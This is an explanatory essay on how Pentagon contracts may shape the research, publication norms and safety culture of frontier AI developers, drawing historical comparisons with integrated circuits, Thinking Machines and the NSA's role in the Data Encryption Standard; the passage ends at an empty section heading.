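# How defense contracts shape the research of civilian frontier AI developers

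## How a defense contract can change a company's research

A defense contract is an agreement under which a country's armed forces pay a company for goods, services or research. Armed forces have bought computers, electronics and rockets from civilian companies for decades. Since 2024 they have also bought from frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies built their models mainly for civilian customers. People disagree about whether a military customer changes what these companies research, what they publish and how they handle the dangers of their products. Older cases from computing and space are relevant to this question.

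The largest of these customers is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It has to buy frontier models because private companies lead the field. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) contrasts AI, which industry funds and advances for civilian uses, with earlier military technologies that grew out of federal funding. The Pentagon wants AI for office work, intelligence analysis, cyber defense and planning operations. In a January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and ordered officials to give three million staff access to leading models.

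### Ways of paying

In an ordinary purchase, the Pentagon buys something the company already sells, such as a chatbot it also sells to banks, so the company need not do any new research. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (the government's general purchasing rules) and its defense supplement, DFARS, govern these purchases and usually research contracts too. But a research contract pays for work whose outcome nobody knows yet, so the two sides must first agree on what the researchers will work on.

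An other transaction agreement is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that it is still a binding contract and can cover either research or a prototype. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines "prototype" broadly, including a pilot or new use of commercial technology for defense purposes, so a company can deliver a prototype without inventing much.

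Officials may sign a prototype agreement if any one of these conditions holds:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution does a significant part of the work;
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

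The Department of Defense's *DoD OT Guide* (2017) defines a nontraditional contractor as one that has gone at least a year without a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Companies of any size can qualify. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database copy of the federal record for OpenAI's 2025 agreement, lists OpenAI as both a large business and a nontraditional participant.

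The statute also lets the Pentagon give participants the production contract without a new competition if it chose them competitively and they complete the prototype. This is a strong incentive, because a small prototype can be worth far more to a company than its price.

Co-funding means the government and the company each pay part of the cost of developing a product. According to the Department of Defense's *Assessment of Cost-Sharing in OT Prototypes* (2017), Pentagon officials once had discretion over whether to ask for it. Congress later required a one-third private share in prototype agreements that met none of the other conditions. A company that puts in its own money will normally want to sell the product to civilians as well, and will design it with them in mind. The federal record shows no private share for OpenAI's agreement, but this is weak evidence of who paid for the underlying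 model, because the statute generally excludes costs that a company incurred before the agreement took effect.

### Channels of influence

A defense contract can most obviously change a company's research through money, though the amount can be smaller than headlines suggest. OpenAI's agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing, and HigherGov still listed about $2 million in a record last modified at the end of March 2026. Two million dollars pays for a handful of engineers, so if money influenced OpenAI's research, it was mostly money that OpenAI hoped to earn later.

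The customer's written requirements affect research more directly. The Pentagon lists what a product must do, the company tests against the list, and its engineers work on whatever fails. In the January 2026 memo, Hegseth told officials to choose AI suppliers partly by whether they could deliver new models within 30 days of public release, and partly by "model objectivity" benchmarks that the Pentagon would write. He also ordered that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy (its contractual rules for customers) forbids it.

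Usage terms in a defense contract may not require any change to the model, but other requirements affect how it is trained. A contract document published in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they rarely decline to do what a user asks. OpenAI said that this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Pentagon's lawyer had first confirmed the document as the signed version, but the Pentagon later said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* predicts that the new terms will clash with commercial safety guardrails and says that companies may split their products into separate lines.

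Developers also gain access to data and users that they could not find elsewhere. Under the contracts described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Pentagon may give developers test datasets built around military uses, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". This access may matter more than the payments, because researchers tend to work on improving the scores they can measure, and the test datasets let them measure performance on military tasks.

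Secrecy rules determine who inside the company can see the work. To handle classified information, the company needs a facility clearance, which requires it to have its key managers vetted and show that foreign owners do not control it. Employees with clearances may not discuss classified work with colleagues who lack them. Without a clearance, even a senior safety researcher cannot look at what a model did on a classified network.

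The Pentagon can also restrict publication about unclassified work, through a standard contract clause. DFARS's *204.404-70 Additional contract clauses* requires contracting officers, who sign for the government, to include the clause when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive for the public. The clause, DFARS's *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), bars the contractor from releasing unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any program related to it, to anyone outside its organization. The ban does not apply if the contracting officer approves the release in writing or the information is already public. Fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, is also exempt, but only if the project involves no protected defense information, the parties negotiated its scope as fundamental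 research, and the officer has confirmed that status in writing.

A company that wants to publish must tell the officer what it will release, where and why, at least 10 business days ahead. It must also put a similar restriction in its subcontracts. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer, so a researcher with a conference deadline has a reason to leave the military results out of the paper, even if the officer would have approved them. With a general-purpose model, it is also hard to tell where a "related" program stops and the company's ordinary research begins.

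Not every deal includes the release clause. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, the law firm Wiley's guide to the 2026 rewrite of the defense rules (DFARS), reports a new convention that a clause does not apply to commercial products or services unless the instructions for using it mention them. The instructions for the release clause do not, so it probably does not apply to an ordinary purchase of a commercial model. Other transaction agreements are not subject to DFARS by default, but the parties can add the clause. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* contains an adapted copy. One has to read a particular AI developer's agreement to know whether the clause applies.

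Export rules add a restriction that outlasts the contract. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a company needs a license to export listed military items and technical data about them, and showing such data to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. If engineers adapt a civilian product so closely to military use that ITAR covers it, the company may have to keep foreign colleagues off the project and turn away foreign customers.

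Influence also spreads through people who move between the Pentagon and companies. Former officials who join companies bring a sense of which problems matter, along with friends who still work at the Pentagon. Under federal law, certain senior officials who expect pay from a defense contractor within two years of leaving must first ask for a written ethics opinion, a requirement covered in the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 3*. Engineers also move from companies to the military. The Intercept found a February 2026 amendment under which OpenAI would place its engineers with military users, including combatant commands.

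The last mechanism is the threat of exclusion or compulsion. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it shuts the supplier out of them. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) sets out one legal route, which covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary of Defense or another authorized official needs an intelligence risk assessment and a joint recommendation from two senior officials. The official must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress.

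The Pentagon used this kind of power against Anthropic in 2026, after the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use. A judge in California found that one supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On September 25, a divided appeals court upheld a second designation, made under a different law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Such disputes can also influence companies that the Pentagon never threatens. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon in public.

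The government can also compel a company to work for it. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a company must generally accept a "rated order" and fill it ahead of ordinary business. An Army order on the website of the shipyard Colonna's (2024) is marked as a rated order and also contains the release clause. Priority is easy to understand for work on a ship, but it is much less clear what it would mean if the government wanted a company to retrain a model.

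### Three outcomes to follow

Safety culture is the set of habits, rules and internal authority by which a company finds, discusses and acts on the dangers of its products. Outsiders can rarely observe the habits, but they can observe a dated change in the company's written safety rules, such as a new exception for military customers or the removal of a test that a model had to pass before release.

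Publication norms are a company's or field's expectations about what to publish and what to withhold about methods, results and risks. System cards, in which developers report a model's abilities, risks and test results, are a good indicator of these norms. If a company publishes a system card for its civilian model but not for the version it adapts for the military, it applies different norms to the two.

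The direction of capabilities work is the choice of which abilities researchers try to build or improve. A model or feature developed specifically for military users is a sign that a defense contract has changed that direction. A product's name is weak evidence of this. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes ChatGPT Mil as tailored to military needs, but the features it lists are ones any large office would want: chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, for unclassified paperwork. A model trained on military data to do a military task would be much better evidence.

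### Selection, competition and the test for each case

Suppose that a year after a developer signs a defense contract, its models refuse fewer requests, its papers disclose less and its engineers work on intelligence analysis. The contract may have caused all, some or none of these changes.

Companies that already want military work are the ones that seek defense contracts, so a contract may not be the cause of a change in a company's research. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that the industry found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which the firms disliked. A company that puts up with those rules probably leaned towards defense before it signed. The order of events does not always show whether a contract caused a change either. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military use in 2024 and signed its Pentagon agreement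 in 2025. The company may have changed its mind for its own reasons and then looked for customers, or it may have changed the policy because it expected the contract, in which case the Pentagon influenced the company before paying it anything.

The other difficulty is that commercial competition pushes research in some of the same directions as defense contracts. Civilian users also complain when a model refuses a harmless request, and companies withhold methods from rivals as well as from foreign armies. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with four developers in July 2025, it asked for AI agents that could carry out whole workflows, which businesses also wanted (CDAO, 2025). Under the 30-day rule, the military even follows the civilian release schedule.

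Economists can sometimes separate these causes by comparing many firms. There are too few frontier developers for that, and much of the paperwork is secret, so each case has to be studied closely. The same four questions apply whether the product is an integrated circuit or a language model. What changed? Did the change come before or after the first talks, and before or after the contract was signed? Who asked for the change? What did similar companies without the contract do over the same period?

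The disputed refusal wording shows why one good answer is not enough. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, which answers the third question about as plainly as a document can. But OpenAI also says it turned the request down, so the document alone cannot show that the models changed. To show that, someone would have to compare refusals in the military and civilian versions, before and after the request.

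The fourth question is the hardest to answer for AI because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed with the Pentagon in the same summer. Researchers can only make weaker comparisons, between a company's military and civilian products, between its conduct before and after the first talks, or between Anthropic after its exclusion and the rivals that stayed.

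## Integrated circuits and parallel computers, two products with military first customers

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit in one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. A parallel computer divides a problem among many processors that work at the same time. In both industries, the federal government, and above all the Pentagon, was the first important customer for young American companies. By 1967 the chip makers were selling mostly to civilians. Thinking Machines, which led the market for parallel supercomputers in 1990, had relied on Pentagon money since its second year. It went bankrupt three years after a newspaper exposed its special treatment.

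One explanation for the difference is that a large commercial market ends a company's dependence on its first customer. If so, that would be reassuring about today's AI developers, who earn most of their money from civilians. The explanation fits chips well but is less convincing for Thinking Machines, which had a chance to sell to businesses and was slow to take it.

### Minuteman, Apollo and the price of a chip

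The Air Force wanted better electronics in the 1950s because its equipment kept breaking down. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, the service's own account from the mid-1960s, reports a twelvefold rise in the number of active electronic components between the B-17 bomber and the B-58. Each component and each connection between components could fail. In 1958 the Air Force asked industry for devices that were smaller, cheaper and at least ten times as reliable as existing components. The Army and Navy had their own miniaturization projects, but the Air Force thought these would not improve reliability enough.

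*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on government and microelectronics, reports that Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government money, and that his design did not fit any of the services' research programs. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then saw how to manufacture such circuits with a process Fairchild already used for transistors. The command was therefore too generous when it gave much of the credit for integrated circuits to the Pentagon's policy and its own management. Texas Instruments did know what the military wanted, however. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize that Texas Instruments was willing to spend its own funds to win.

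Civilian buyers were doubtful at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. Slomovic credits two government decisions with moving the chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, an intercontinental nuclear missile.

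The Apollo computer used about 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, for a total of roughly $4 million to $6 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Texas Instruments won a contract in the fall of 1962 to design and produce a set of custom circuits for Minuteman II (the museum gives their number as 13 in one place and 22 in another). By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of chips. Both buyers could justify a high price because chips saved weight and power, and because nobody can repair a missile or a spacecraft in flight.

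Large orders lowered costs by giving manufacturers practice. Making a chip takes many steps, any of which can spoil it, and engineers learn from each batch where things go wrong. Mowery reports that production costs fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, five doublings, a 32-fold increase, would cut the cost of a chip to between 17 and 33 percent of its starting level. The government paid for the early doublings, when chips were too expensive for almost anyone else.

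The orders improved reliability in much the same way. The military set strict limits on failures and gave manufacturers detailed feedback on how their parts performed. It also made progress payments, so companies did not have to wait until delivery to be paid. By 1964 the circuits in the Apollo guidance computer had run for 19 million hours with two failures, one of them caused by moving the computer. The military made its suppliers more careful about reliability, which is only one part of safety.

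Prices soon fell for civilian buyers. In May 1964 the trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported a price war in which Fairchild offered cheap "industrial" chips that matched the military versions except that they worked over a narrower temperature range. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many circuits had once cost more than $100, while some industrial ones now sold for about a dollar. Competition for civilian customers explains part of that fall, but companies could compete on price only because they had already learned to make the chips in quantity, and the government had bought most of those early chips.

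The economist John Tilton compiled the standard figures on who bought American integrated circuits, and Slomovic reproduces them. Subtracting federal purchases from total shipments gives the sales to all other buyers.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Other purchases ($ million) | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
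| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The last column includes purchases by NASA and other civilian agencies, though writers often treat it as the military share. Tilton had to estimate the government's purchases for the first three years. Electronics World put the military share in 1964 at about 65 percent, compared with Tilton's federal figure of 85 percent. NASA's orders for Apollo probably account for some of the gap.

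Chip makers kept selling to the military, their first customer, and federal purchases rose every year, but sales to everyone else grew much faster. Between 1965 and 1968, federal purchases doubled while other sales rose ninefold.

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) asks of six technologies whether commercial development would have come anyway, perhaps more slowly. For integrated circuits, the evidence best fits the view that it would have come without Minuteman and Apollo, but more slowly. Two companies had invented the chip with their own money, and at least one computer maker was eager to use it. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, the start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped a computer with integrated circuits in 1964. But IBM did not do so until 1969, and without government orders the start-up would have faced much higher prices.

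The military also influenced the choice of material. It wanted transistors that worked at temperatures too high for germanium, which gave companies an early reason to learn to use silicon. Silicon later proved better suited to integrated circuits for other reasons, so the industry would probably have switched anyway.

### Fairchild's limit on military research

Fairchild, whose chips went into the Apollo computer, was happy to sell to the military but kept military research contracts to a small part of its laboratory's work. Noyce thought government funding weakened researchers' incentives, and he doubted that many military officers could judge what a semiconductor laboratory should do next. In 1964 he estimated that an initial $2 million of government research money had led to about $100 million of research and development spending, much of it companies' own money.

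Noyce had an interest in this view, since his company made its money selling products, but the wider record mostly supports him. Mowery cites Tilton's finding that new semiconductor firms, including Fairchild and Texas Instruments, made 63 percent of the industry's sales in 1959 but received only 22 percent of federal research contracts, with most of the money going to older electronics companies. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that Slomovic quotes concluded that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defense-sponsored projects. Still, a research contract did not prevent commercial success, since Texas Instruments accepted $1.15 million from the Air Force to design and make silicon circuits and also did very well.

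The policy gave Fairchild control over its laboratory, but the military still influenced its research, because even a company that pays for its own research will work on whatever its main customer wants to buy. In 1963 nearly every integrated circuit went to the government, which wanted chips that could survive heat, cold and years of service.

Fairchild's policy probably did more to protect its freedom to publish and sell. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, worried in 1948 that the military would classify its new transistor. It could wait until a week before the public announcement to tell the military about the device because it had invented the transistor without government money. The military did not ask for secrecy, and later helped spread the technology by paying to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a 1951 symposium on transistors.

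By the late 1970s the Pentagon was a minor customer for chips and had trouble getting the ones it wanted. In 1979 it started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program to develop advanced chips for weapons. This time it restricted exports, publication and commercial use, because it feared the Soviet Union would copy the results. The contractors had put in about $300 million of their own money and wanted to sell the technology to civilians.

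Intel, which Noyce had co-founded after leaving Fairchild, refused to take part, as did Advanced Micro Devices. Slomovic reports that both cited the risk of severe security restrictions as a reason. Intel went on to develop the 80486, a processor with more than a million transistors, for the commercial market. In the early 1960s a chip company could hardly have turned down the government. Intel's ability to do so by 1979 and keep growing is good evidence that civilian sales had freed chip makers from that dependence.

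### The Mansfield Amendment and Strategic Computing

The Pentagon has also paid for computer research with no planned product. Much of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, which the Pentagon created in 1958 as ARPA to fund risky, long-range work. In the 1960s the agency's computing office gave university researchers considerable freedom. Congress made this harder in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA's managers still had to be ready to explain what the armed forces would get for the money.

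DARPA began its Strategic Computing program in this setting in 1983. The main history of the program is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002). DARPA commissioned the book, argued with the historians' university over who would control the findings, and then withdrew its funding. The responsible official feared that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's records, but they finished the book and kept their independence.

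According to their account, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, hoping to achieve machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, pictured the program as a pyramid. Better tools and methods for making chips formed the base. Above them came the chips, then new kinds of computer, then AI software, and finally machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Progress at each level was supposed to make the next one possible.

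DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to sell this plan to people outside the field. He linked it to President Reagan's military buildup and to fears about Japan, which had started a large computing program of its own. He also insisted on military applications. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes his disagreement with Kahn, who thought it foolish to promise particular applications of such uncertain technology. Cooper thought DARPA would not get a larger computing budget without them.

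They settled on three. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that DARPA meant each to appeal to one of the main services: a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy.

Each application turned a broad ambition into specific research problems. An autonomous land vehicle had to recognize a road and avoid obstacles, so it needed computer vision. A pilot's assistant had to follow spoken requests in a noisy cockpit and give advice quickly. Naval battle management needed software that could reason about many ships, aircraft and threats as the situation changed.

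Researchers working towards a demonstration have a clear goal, but also a reason to prefer whatever will work on the day. A team can get a vehicle along one test road without learning much about vision in general. Roland and Shiman titled part of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

The military purpose's effect on AI research as a whole is harder to judge. DARPA had funded work on computers and their users since 1962, and many researchers would have studied vision and speech anyway. Roland and Shiman also conclude that DARPA's managers cared little whether a technology was military or civilian and stressed military benefits mainly when Congress or the services demanded it. The three applications were partly a way to sell the program, and they probably affected the choice of demonstrations and deadlines more than the choice of scientific questions.

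The program did not achieve machine intelligence. DARPA kept the successful parts, mostly in computer hardware, and regrouped them as "high performance computing". The new goals were "grand challenges" such as modeling the climate and working out how proteins fold, which required a lot of computing power but no AI. A company that had built its machines for machine intelligence now had to adapt.

### Thinking Machines and its patron

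Thinking Machines was such a company. Danny Hillis, a graduate student in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 simple processors that he hoped would work a little like a brain. It would have cost too much for a university to build, so in May 1983 he founded the company with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and Sheryl Handler, who became its chief executive. Investors including William Paley, the founder of the broadcaster CBS, put in $16 million.

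Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, describes an early argument at Thinking Machines about who its computer was for. Howard Resnikov, a research director, wanted a flexible design that could solve many kinds of practical problems. Hillis and Handler wanted a machine for AI researchers, and after about a year they won. In 1984 the company took Hillis's design to DARPA, which wanted computers that would help weapons recognize targets and understand spoken orders. DARPA gave the company a multiyear contract worth $4.5 million.

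Hillis had chosen AI before DARPA paid him, so the contract did not redirect his research but let him continue with a machine that few others would buy. The first model, the CM-1, cost $5 million, more than most AI laboratories could afford. It could not run FORTRAN, the standard programming language of science, or do the kind of arithmetic that most scientific work needs. Thinking Machines sold seven, and DARPA subsidized most of the sales.

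The CM-2, which the company announced in 1986, fixed both faults. Many early customers did most of their computing on its conventional arithmetic chips and ignored the 64,000 small processors that made the machine special. DARPA kept arranging sales, and in 1989 the company made its first profit, $700,000 on revenues of $45 million. Lew Tucker, one of its research directors, told Taubes that the company's charter was "to build an interesting machine" and that nobody had asked it to work out the commercial profit.

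As DARPA's interest moved to scientific computing, it gave Thinking Machines a first contract of $12 million towards a computer that could do a trillion calculations a second. The company became secretive about the resulting machine, the CM-5. Handler's managers forbade employees to discuss it in the cafeteria, and they skipped the name CM-3 to confuse spies. They were worried about rival computer companies, so the secrecy owed more to commercial competition than to the Pentagon.

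In August 1991 the Wall Street Journal reported that DARPA had subsidized Thinking Machines' sale of about 24 Connection Machines, sometimes paying the full price. The subsidies totaled $55 million, a fifth of all the revenue the company had earned. Competitors were furious, and the Bush administration ended the arrangement. Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994.

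### Why Thinking Machines failed

When Thinking Machines lost its special treatment, DARPA was leading a new computing program with a projected budget of several billion dollars through 1996, but the company now had to compete for the money. This timing supports Taubes, who rejects the explanation usually given at the time, that the end of the Cold War had cut science funding and ruined a great company. The end of the Cold War did matter indirectly. It reduced DARPA's interest in military supercomputing, so the company's main patron stopped wanting the machine that Hillis most wanted to build.

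Taubes himself blames bad management. Handler signed a ten-year lease at about $37 a square foot when a software company across the street was paying $8. She turned down every merger and a public share offering while the company was still in demand. Managers argued for 18 months before they agreed to use cheap standard processors in the CM-5, as competitors were already doing. The CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when the company announced it in October 1991.

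Henry Burkhardt, who founded the rival company Kendall Square Research, blamed the subsidies. He told reporters that companies living on government money "have no interest in solving customers' problems". Burkhardt was competing for the same market, however, and his own company did without DARPA's favor but still stopped making computers in 1994, after an accounting scandal. Parallel computing was a hard business for everyone, because IBM, Cray and Fujitsu were all entering it and cheap microprocessors were removing the advantage of custom designs.

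The mismanagement and the subsidies are hard to separate. A company that must find its own customers usually learns quite soon if it has built the wrong product. Thinking Machines went several years without that pressure. Hillis and Handler made the original mistake, but DARPA's support made it much easier for them to persist.

DARPA may not have minded that the company behind the Connection Machine failed. An agency that wants to advance a technology can gain from a failed company if others take up its ideas, though the company's employees and investors do not share that gain. Gilliam compares the Connection Machine with ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer that DARPA backed in the 1960s, and notes that people still disagree about whether either investment succeeded.

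The comparison with chips therefore supports the commercial-market explanation, but a civilian market helps only a company that has a suitable product and is willing to sell it before the first customer loses interest. Military and civilian customers for integrated circuits wanted nearly the same thing, so a company could serve both from one production line. In parallel computing, DARPA and the AI laboratories wanted something that most other customers did not.

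DARPA had helped Intel's supercomputer business too, but Intel could withstand losing the agency's favor because it sold chips all over the world. Thinking Machines also had a chance to sell to businesses. It had sold two machines to American Express, and by 1992 analysts expected companies that wanted to search their customer records to be the main source of growth. Its managers discussed setting up a business group but made little progress. Hillis later complained that the real money was in handling Wal-Mart's inventory. After Handler's removal, a new chief executive finally turned to business customers and looked for a partner. Sun and IBM were interested, but neither would take on the company's debts, which included $36 million in future rent.

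## IBM, RSA and the National Security Agency

The Pentagon was mainly a customer for the chip makers and Thinking Machines. But the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has reasons both to strengthen civilian encryption and to weaken it. It wants American banks to have good encryption, but foreign governments can use the same products, and the agency may then be unable to read their messages.

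In the 1970s the NSA advised IBM on a cipher that became a federal standard, and IBM kept an important discovery secret for about 18 years. In the 2000s, according to Reuters, the agency paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract to favor a random number generator that the agency had designed and could probably break.

### The making of the Data Encryption Standard

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of ones and zeros, so that only someone with the key can read it. IBM started work on one in the early 1970s because a bank wanted to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Don Coppersmith, a mathematician on the IBM team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that a thief who tapped an unprotected line could copy the message authorizing a withdrawal and resend it until the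 machine was empty.

The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, wanted a cipher for the government's unclassified data. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the bureau's successor, few people in business or universities knew much about encryption, so the bureau asked the NSA to help judge the candidates. IBM submitted its cipher, and the NSA gave Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, a security clearance and worked with him on the design. In 1977 the bureau adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

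DES had a 56-bit key, while one version of an earlier IBM cipher had used 128 bits. Some outside cryptographers suspected that the NSA had shortened the key so that it could break the cipher, or had hidden a "trap door" in the design. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reports that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", helped indirectly with the design of the cipher's lookup tables, known as S-boxes, and certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness. The committee's staff investigated the suspicions, found no tampering and concluded that IBM had made all the decisions itself.

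The full study was classified, so outsiders could not check the evidence. But the summary states openly that IBM decided on a 56-bit key after the NSA had argued for a shorter key.

Accounts differ on the NSA's role in the S-boxes. Dickie George, technical director of the agency's defensive branch, told a conference that "we had to change the S-boxes" to make them resist practical attacks, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). George had pieced his account together from old notes, which did not all agree. Coppersmith, who worked on the S-boxes, describes them as IBM's design and mentions only technical advice from the agency. It is still unclear who made which change, but both men say the changes made the cipher stronger.

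### The arithmetic of a 56-bit key

Each bit of a key can be 0 or 1, so a 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who knows nothing else can try them one by one and will find the right key, on average, about halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the work of searching them.

*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) describes a machine that the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed to search for DES keys. It would have a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, and would cost about $20 million. At 10^12 keys a second, the search times are as follows.

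| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours |
| 57 bits | 1.4 × 10^17 | 40 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^19 years |

Other experts thought such a machine was a long way off. At a workshop in 1976, officials said a search would take 17,000 years on the bureau's existing computers. Most participants thought special equipment would take two to ten years to build, cost $10 million to $12 million, and then need six months to ten years to try every key. The scientists the Senate staff consulted overwhelmingly thought DES was safe for at least five to ten years.

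That forecast was reasonable, but people went on using DES for much longer. George said that the evaluators made no provision for lengthening the key because they had not expected DES to last so long. Schneier recalls in *The Legacy of DES* that a machine costing $220,000 found a DES key in a few days in 1998. By then cryptographers had devised triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with a longer key, but anyone still relying on plain DES was exposed. The agency's advice on key length did weaken DES, though at first only against attackers with a great deal of money.

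### How differential cryptanalysis works

DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits, using 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. It then uses the output to alter the other half. An attacker who tries to trace one message through these rounds soon loses track of the bits, because unknown key bits enter every S-box.

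Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following the difference between two messages. Write ⊕ for a bit-by-bit comparison that gives 1 where two strings differ and 0 where they match. DES mixes in the key with the same operation, so if a and b are the two messages and k is the key:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key has dropped out. The attacker does not know what enters the S-box, but does know how the two inputs differ.

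The S-boxes then scramble the difference, but unevenly. For the first S-box, there are 32 pairs of inputs whose difference is 110100. There are 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would produce each one twice. Only eight of them occur, and one, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

The attacker links such bets from round to round. The chance of winning them all is roughly the product of the separate chances, which is tiny, so the attacker has the target machine encrypt an enormous number of message pairs. When a pair's final outputs differ in the predicted way, the bets were probably right in every round, and the attacker can work back to some of the key bits. After enough pairs, the attacker can tell the correct key from the rest.

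IBM's team knew about this attack by 1974 and wrote design rules to defeat it. Under one rule, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so the example above is as uneven as the rules allowed. Other rules made differences spread, so that the attacker would have to predict the output differences of many S-boxes at once. Coppersmith calculates an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, apart from one pattern for which the team wrote a separate rule. Over 16 rounds, the attacker would need about 26 correct predictions, each with a chance of at most one in four, and the chance of getting them all right is roughly one in 4.5 million billion.

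Biham and Shamir tested how much the design of the S-boxes mattered by replacing them. With random S-boxes, their basic attack usually needed about a million pairs of messages. With random S-boxes in which each row of the table contained every possible output once, as in IBM's design, it needed between 2^43 and 2^47 pairs. Against the real S-boxes it needed 2^57 pairs, which is more work than trying every key. A refined version needed 2^47 messages, about 140 trillion, but the attacker still had to choose them all and get the target to encrypt them.

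This is good evidence that IBM's secret knowledge protected the public, and that a cipher designed without it could have been very weak. The protection did not fully extend to linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui found in the early 1990s. Coppersmith admits that a stricter rule would have made DES more resistant to this attack, but as far as he remembers, the team did not use that rule. He also refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had known about.

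### What open research lost

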